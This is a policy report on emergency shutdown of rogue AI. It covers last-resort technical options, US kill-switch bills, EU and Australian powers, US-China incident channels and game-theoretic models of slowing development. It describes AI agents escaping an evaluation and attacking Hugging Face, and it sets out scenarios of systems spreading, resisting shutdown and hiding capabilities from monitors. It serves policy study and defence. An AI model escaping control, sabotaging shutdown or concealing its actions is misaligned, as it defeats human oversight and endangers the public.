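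Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it, but they do not offer a plan of their own. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would rely on the AI company to disable or throttle its technical processes, DW reports. In the middle-range scenario, the company that built the model cannot do that.

### Last resorts for a system that has spread

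Barnett and colleagues expect that governments may not take a halt seriously until AI has already done substantial harm. Their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan begins with an emergency shutdown and continues with worldwide monitoring of compute. For the emergency, they list four kinds of measures:

- **Finding the system.** Investigators trace the hardware it runs on, for instance through its internet addresses.
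- **Slowing its spread.** Besides the identity checks described above, defenders look for security flaws in advance, and governments urge people not to cooperate with a rogue system.
- **Last-resort shutdown.** If the system runs only in data centres, Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown technically fairly straightforward. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could stop it.
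- **Circuit breakers in society.** Stock markets, power grids and supply chains need fail-safes that keep one failure from causing others.

Their optimism about data centres concerns the technology, so it doesn't contradict Colgan and colleagues' legal findings. The societal circuit breakers limit the damage the system can do, so they are useful even if investigators never find it.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme options for countering a system that has spread around the world. Vermeer chose options that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice. He considered only threats to humanity at large or to the survival of the US government.

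One option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, which could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds its effect highly uncertain, partly because buildings shield the equipment inside, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The pulse would probably badly damage the power grid and other services that people need to survive and to fight the AI system. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. He concludes that it may not be a viable option. He writes that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better if the authorities knew where the system was running.

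A global internet shutdown would make it harder for an AI system to spread and coordinate its copies. However, the internet has few central points of failure, and many organisations in several countries would have to act together. Even then, a capable system might find other routes. The shutdown would also cut off services that finance, public safety and industry depend on. If it succeeded, it would only contain the system, and responders would still have to remove it without using the internet.

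The remaining option is to send specialised AI after the rogue system. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", which would spread and use up the computing power that the system needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete its copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, and they would cause less direct damage. But nobody has shown that they would work, and they could escape control themselves. A hunter/killer AI might become a second rogue system, and limits strict enough to prevent that might make it too weak to win. Its main advantage would be computing power, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to use whatever computers it could find.

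Vermeer considers using the options in layers, with specialised AI to remove the system, an internet shutdown to keep it from spreading again, and an electromagnetic pulse only if everything else has failed. He concludes that even combined, existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. He also recommends that countries and companies plan together before a crisis, so that they could act quickly at local and national level and do less damage than a unilateral attempt to disable computers everywhere.

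## Who has the legal power to order a slowdown or shutdown

Officials who want to stop an AI system need the legal power to order it as well as the technical means. In July 2026, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, leaving it under state laws and general-purpose statutes. Since then, members of Congress have proposed several bills but passed none. Even without a dedicated law, the US government had already used its powers over exports to cause one developer to withdraw its newest models.

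### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model would identify security flaws in software and show how to exploit them.

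The department restricted access only for foreign nationals. US export law generally treats giving controlled technology to foreigners as an export, even when they are inside the country. But Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so everyone lost access, including Americans. Later in June, the department lifted the controls and Anthropic made the models available again.

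The episode shows that a government can get a frontier model withdrawn without new legislation. It also shows that a narrow order can in effect shut a model down for everyone if the developer can't tell which users are restricted. A company that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving most of them.

However, export law is a poor basis for an emergency protocol. It exists to keep technology from foreigners, and an agent that escapes from an American company and attacks American targets may involve no foreigners. WilmerHale's doubts about applying export rules to services that ship nothing might also apply here. Courts have few chances to settle such questions because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the judicial review that agencies ordinarily face.

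### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create a power designed for AI emergencies and give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the sponsors said they wanted the bill to address that attack and the problem with Anthropic's models.

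The sponsor's copy of the U.S. House bill sets two main tests for coverage. The computing power used to develop the AI system must be worth more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. CISA would update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after.

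At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, that is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the EU's and California's thresholds. If cloud prices halved, the same money would buy almost 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. As computing gets cheaper, larger training runs therefore fall below a threshold set in dollars, unless CISA adjusts it.

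The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident", all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
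- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is much broader than the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Read literally, the definition could also cover a customer-service agent that briefly pursues the wrong goal. CISA would have to ignore most such cases to avoid being overwhelmed.

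Deliberate misuse fits the list less well. If someone tricks a model into helping make a pathogen, the model has not necessarily concealed anything or resisted a shutdown, so the government might have no covered incident to act on until 10 people had died.

Within the same 90 days, CISA would issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The list doesn't include stopping a training run.

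The compulsory list also omits throttling. CISA only has to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, which the bill calls a "deployment-corrections framework", a term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The measures include slowing inference, limiting users' access, reducing the system's compute, disabling a capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. They would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, before an incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the ability to throttle as a requirement, but under the bill's text CISA could consider it and leave it out.

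An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred. The bill does not require either of them to agree.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can range from suspending one account to a full shutdown.
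3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of what the system did), notifies operators and users, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. CISA verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary also reports to Congress on the incident and the order.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
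6. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Preserving the weights lets investigators study the system after it stops. It also rules out, at least at first, destroying the model, which is the most drastic correction O'Brien and colleagues describe. The audit adds the verification that is missing when a company restrains itself. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions under which the Secretary must lift it.

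The bill has made little progress since July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is 31 representatives and 11 senators short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus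 on which ideas could make it into a final law.

### Would it have worked in July?

The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running and that "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, does not require a controlled environment.

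A second difficulty is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, as Broadband Breakfast points out, while the attack came mainly from an internal research model. Of the models involved, the bill might reach only GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold. Congress could fix both problems by covering models in internal use and by limiting the testing exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Developers would still be free to provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed laboratory.

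Even if a court had decided that the bill covered the attack, the Secretary would still have needed to know which company to send the order to. Nobody could have named OpenAI as the source until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The need to identify a company also offers some protection against false alarms. When Homeland Security Secretary Mullin repeated a contact's suspicion about superintelligence in November, he had no particular company's system to shut down.

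The reporting deadline would not have helped much either. A company has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of a covered incident, so OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on 4 August. If the 15 days had started on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found a serious compromise in the same evaluation, the report would have been due on 20 July, the same day OpenAI made the connection to the attack. A 72-hour deadline starting on 5 July would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the attack began.

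In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law to immediately resolve a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as a target instead of competing to be safer. His doubt about speed is well founded for a two-day attack, but weaker for an incident that continues for weeks or one where a company knows its system is dangerous and refuses to stop it. The duty to maintain shutdown controls could also help in a fast emergency, because the company could use them without waiting for an order.

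One clause could weaken that duty. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose shutdown control failed when somebody needed it.

### When a fine is cheaper than obeying

The bill sets a maximum fine of $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion earns:

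$40 billion / 365 ≈ $110 million a day

The maximum fine is about 18% of that, or a little over four hours of revenue. The smallest company the bill covers has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so each day of noncompliance could cost it more than two weeks' revenue. The penalty is therefore weakest against the companies most likely to have the most capable models.

The incentive to obey is clearer when the fine is compared with the model's own revenue. If the model earns more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, the company loses more by obeying the order than by paying the fine, ignoring operating costs. A flagship model at one of the largest developers could easily earn that much. The Secretary also has to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a fine, and the maximum is not automatic.

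Apart from the fine, the Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for an order against the company. A company that defies the order risks contempt penalties, and few large companies would want their customers to see them defy a court. If the fine has to deter companies by itself, it would work better as a percentage of revenue than as a fixed sum.

### The FRONTIER Act

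A second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the government act before an incident. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict such a model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

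The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The bill therefore covers the pathogen case that the AI Kill Switch Act handles badly. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", which leaves the Secretary considerable discretion.

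The emergency procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The Secretary must justify the order at an expedited hearing. The developer can then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there.

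The time limits in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, protect developers from an order that continues only because nobody reviews it. The bill also forbids the Secretary to repeat a provisional order unless the facts are materially different. This could be a problem if investigators need more than 45 days to establish what a system can do, because the restriction would end before they finished.

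An order could cover sales as well as development and internal use, where the July attack began. It could apply to particular groups of users or last until the developer adds specified safeguards. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. The order would bind anyone who knows of it and helps the developer get around it, which could include a cloud company that keeps a suspended model running.

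These powers would reach further than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the July attack might not have justified using them. The known damage was far below $1 billion, so the Secretary would have had to argue that the agents might cause that much. The reporting rules would have applied more clearly. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, which was not written by a lawyer, argues that any escape from a testing sandbox would need a report. The bill exempts evaluations only when they are designed to make a model deceive its developer.

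The bill would also require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The government would therefore rely less on developers to report themselves, although developers would still choose and pay their own assessors.

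The fine for violating an emergency order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, half the maximum under the AI Kill Switch Act. But wilful violations would be crimes, which would deter executives more than a fine their company can afford.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal authority to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another restriction like the one in June, which was subject to limited judicial review. But the Commerce Department could still impose a similar restriction and justify it as an export control. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, it would have to decide how this exclusive power fits with the Homeland Security Secretary's power over incidents that have already happened.

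The size threshold is a weak point in this bill too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it, so covering dangerous models trained with fewer operations would require a new act of Congress.

The bill's future is uncertain, partly because, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports. Lau and colleagues say that Trahan is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

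### A ban, and a promise

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, whether or not there is an emergency, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The law's definition of superintelligence includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and those capable of dominating humans. The campaigner David Kyler writes in *Legislation to control AI is promising* that the law would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safeguards.

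A ban avoids some of the problems of a shutdown order, since nobody has to detect an attack or identify the company within hours. But it requires a definition of the banned system that regulators can apply before the system exists. Today's models already exceed most people at some cognitive tasks and fail at others, so a developer could argue that its model does not match human performance overall. Regulators would need tests, a threshold for training compute, or both.

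The White House accord of September 2026 gives no one the legal power to order a slowdown or shutdown. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. An auditor who found a danger could warn the company, but the accord would give the government no legal means to intervene if the company carried on. The accord could still help build the staff and habits that an enforceable system would need.

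### What other governments can order

The European Union already has a power that the US bills would create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the large models behind most chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

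A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion. The maximum daily fine for defying an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would add up to the same amount in 60 days.

The Commission's procedure suits a dispute about a product better than an attack in progress. The Act encourages discussion with the developer before any formal measure and sets no emergency timetable. It also generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have trouble restricting an internal model like the one behind most of the July attack. Withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop it from running elsewhere.

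In Australia, independent MP Andrew Gee introduced the AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill on 7 September. The Cowra Guardian reports that the bill would require certain advanced AI systems to have mechanisms for restricting, suspending or shutting them down, and would let the government intervene in "serious circumstances". The bill would also stop the construction of new AI data centres, and major expansions of existing ones, until Parliament had set up safeguards and voted to end the moratorium. Existing data centres could keep operating, so the moratorium would limit growth in Australia's computing power without slowing systems already running there. Parliament has not scheduled further debate, and private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

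| Measure | Trigger | Power | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The Commerce Department decides to control a technology | Restrict foreigners' access | In force; the June restriction has ended |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Order proportionate action, up to shutdown, with no expiry date | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, sale or internal use, for 45 and then 90 days | Bill under revision |
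| Superintelligence ban | Development or deployment of a system that meets the definition | Permanent ban, with a temporary pause on advanced AI | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about systemic risk | Require safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force |
| Australian bill | "Serious circumstances" | Restrict, suspend or shut down; no new AI data centres | Private member's bill |
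| White House accord | None | None | Voluntary |

### Models that run abroad

In September 2026, the UK government rejected calls for a shutdown power, or AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The argument in that headline is that systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. If Britain shut down a dangerous model at home, the same model or a similar one would still be available abroad.

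This is a strong argument against relying on a national switch to prevent superintelligence, because a British order has little force against a company whose staff, chips and model weights are all in Texas. It is a much weaker argument against having any emergency power. Wherever its developer was based, a rogue system could copy itself to British data centres, and British officials would then need the authority to stop those copies. They might also need to disconnect a hospital or a power company from a foreign model that had started to malfunction. These steps could reduce the harm in Britain, though they would not end the danger worldwide.

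Location also affects which governments can make decisions that reach users in other countries. In June, a decision by one US department led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users worldwide. The British government had no comparable power to stop the models or keep them running.

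## Coordination between states in an AI crisis

When a dangerous AI system is running in another country, a government needs that country's help because its own orders don't apply there. Most plans for such help concern the United States and China, which are far ahead of other countries in AI. In September 2026, the two agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not publicly explained how it would work.

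### The first hours

Suppose agents built by an American company break into hospital computers in China. The Chinese government would need four things from Washington.

The first is notice. If the company already knows that its agents have escaped, it can send an early message so that the hospitals can disconnect vulnerable equipment and Chinese officials learn that nobody ordered an attack. But the developer may not yet know that its agents are responsible, as happened in July. The victim may then have to send the first message, and will send it too late if it waits until it knows whom to blame.

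China also needs help with attribution, which means establishing whose system it is and whether anyone directed it. Chinese investigators might trace the traffic to a rented server in Virginia, but only the companies involved could match the times and stolen credentials against their own logs. A mistake in attribution could do more harm than the original attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the fear behind the new channel, which is that an automated system responds to an apparent attack, a system on the other side responds in turn, and the conflict grows faster than people can intervene.

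The next step is a request to restrict particular systems. The requesting state has to name a model, an account or a data centre, and specify the restriction and how long it should last. A request to freeze one account for 24 hours is much easier to grant than one to shut down a flagship model, partly because a rival could invent an emergency to get the model shut down.

Finally, China needs evidence that the Americans did what it asked. The end of the attack is some evidence, but the agents may have moved elsewhere or paused. Fuller proof is sensitive for both countries. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Showing an inspector that certain machines are switched off would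 reveal much less.

### The channel agreed in September

US officials proposed a US-China channel for AI incidents when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the almost identical announcements that the two governments published after the summit. The governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text used "AI".

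*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) sees no means of enforcement or verification in the plan, so it treats the plan as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such a measure is a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and accidental escalation less likely. On that view, the channel could provide notice and perhaps help with attribution, but it would not oblige anyone to restrict a system or prove that they had done so.

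Experts disagree about when a government should use the US-China incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like July's, but between the two countries, would meet Triolo's threshold and probably not Chan's. If even a small share of the tens of thousands of episodes under review crossed a border, Triolo's threshold could produce so many reports that officials miss the urgent ones. The governments could use both thresholds, reporting unauthorised access in a regular written list and serious harm in an immediate call. Chan's colleague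 Melanie Sisson would want the call to reach both leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

Triolo also points out that each government first needs a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. Washington can't pass on a warning it never received, and the bills that would require such reports are still before Congress. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, a warning might reach Beijing on the 16th day, too late to be much help in responding to the crisis.

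### What the November meeting added

In a New York speech in November, Bessent said the United States and China were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UA.News reported in *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* that the leaders' next meeting was supposed to advance the dialogue.

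Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

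*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Much depends on how "major" is defined and on whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A working rule could still help in an AI crisis by putting a person between a misread cyberattack and a military response, but it would not address an escaped commercial agent.

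Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The two governments have not publicly settled what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one, who answers the call, or how the other side protects what it learns. There is also no sign yet that either government could use the channel to ask the other to restrict a system.

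### Making a channel work

Past crisis hotlines between states have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used it dozens of times, according to the national-security magazine War on the Rocks. The United States and China have also agreed on several crisis links, but China rarely uses them during crises.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, therefore emphasises preparation before a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe the institute's groundwork in Shanghai and Beijing, where they tested frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground. They argue that cooperating on risks neither country can manage alone is a strategic choice, not a concession.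 IST's CATALINK project also aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Resilience would matter in an AI crisis because an AI system capable of hacking might disrupt ordinary communications or send fake messages.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides benefit. Their subgroups would include technical officials and industry representatives. Companies need to take part because they hold the logs. The two governments could also test the communication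 line with an invented incident at an unannounced hour, and measure how long it takes to reach someone who understands the message.

Keeping the scope of talks narrow is difficult. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends excluding export controls from the talks and including technical experts alongside senior officials, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. But the chip records that could help locate a runaway system exist largely because of export controls, and the US tightened those controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

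### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home, and China objects to intrusive checks. A serious AI crisis could change this quickly by making inaction more harmful to states than cooperation. Governments would then turn to whatever proposals were ready, so Wilkinson and colleagues want diplomats to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks now, made of modules that states can adopt separately, with red lines for unacceptable risks already written in. They also propose giving national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis.

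The best precedent for an agreement between states on AI emergencies is the response to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, states adopted one convention that requires them to notify others of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders, and another on mutual assistance. The drafters worked quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects shortly before the accident. An AI agreement might similarly start with a module on notification, which requires no access to model weights, and leave restrictions and inspections to later modules.

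The other precedents are weaker models for an emergency. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks, but these are standards that national regulators put into law over many years, not a treaty. The WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 strengthened national cyber authorities and clarified some norms. The paper uses Covid-19 as a warning because the global response was disjointed. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that although crises have reliably produced some kind of governance, it has not reliably been good.

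Relying on a crisis is also risky because governments might not be in a position to negotiate after a civilisational catastrophe. Chernobyl frightened the world's governments but left them intact, which favoured negotiation. The plan works best if the first serious incident is large enough to change minds but small enough to recover from, and nobody can control its size. Signing a draft before the crisis would avoid this problem, but states would first have to overcome the present deadlock.

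### When slowing down pays

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has committed to slowing AI development, although some company leaders have asked for a slower pace. Trump has argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead, KJZZ reports. Bessent calls the lead of US laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China suggests a slowdown could be used to hamper its developers, according to Tom's Hardware. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), but such cooperation would not require anyone to slow development.

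CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes the tension on both sides. Each state wants the best models in order to compete, and each faces the danger that such models create threats it can't manage. Simple invented payoffs show what follows, with higher numbers better:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
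| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Let p be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will slow. The expected payoffs for the United States are:

slowing: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or when p is at least two thirds. If Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing will slow, slowing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. Beijing faces the same choice and also races. Both end up with 2, although each would have preferred to slow if the other did. In this version, mistrust prevents them from slowing, and information can help.

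Notifying other states helps because a state won't slow down for a danger it doesn't know about. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China discovers the danger on its own, and a 90% chance that it slows down if it knows. Then p, the chance that China slows down, is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, which is too low. If the United States shares the evidence and China believes it, p rises to 90%.

Verification works on doubts about what the other side is really doing. Suppose Washington starts at 50%, and inspectors would detect a hidden race 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability that China has slowed becomes:

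0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

Even inspectors who catch half of all hidden races would bring p to exactly two thirds. Fast detection also reduces the loss from misplaced trust. If a deceived state can resume racing early enough to get 1 instead of 0, slowing is worthwhile once p reaches 50%.

The outcome changes if racing while the other side slows is worth more than 4. It might be worth 5, for example, if a government expects the first superintelligence to bring a lasting military advantage. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every probability p. Even if Washington is certain that China has slowed, it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they slowed. They would still race even with a perfect hotline and perfect inspectors.

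A penalty could lower the payoff from racing alone. If a state caught racing alone loses 2, for instance through trade sanctions, and inspectors always catch it, the payoff falls from 5 to 3 and the two-thirds threshold returns. With 80% detection, the threshold is about 77%. The same arithmetic applies to any permanent cap on training. Evidence about the danger could also lower the payoff, by convincing a government that it would not control the superintelligence it built. The chance to share such evidence is a reason to hold the dialogue even if it produces no agreement.

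### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A harsher way to discourage racing is to threaten the racer's project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, through anything from covert interference to, at the extreme, a military attack. Each state expects this and therefore holds back. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are hard to hide and protect.

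In the payoff example, suppose that a state racing alone gets 5 if left undisturbed and 1 if a rival sabotages its project. A 50% chance of sabotage lowers the expected payoff to 3, and slowing is worthwhile again if the other side is likely enough to slow. This requires no treaty or inspectors, but each state has to know roughly how far its rivals have got.

Critics object that sabotage could escalate into war between nuclear powers. The danger also affects whether anyone would believe the threat. A state that lets its rival race alone gets 0. Suppose successful sabotage restores it to 2, while a war costs it 30. With a war risk of w, sabotage is worth:

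2 × (1 − w) − 30w

This is positive only if w is below about 6%. If w is 10%, a rational government would not carry out the threat, and a rival that understood this would not be deterred. But a government that believes its rival is weeks from success might act anyway, perhaps on poor intelligence.

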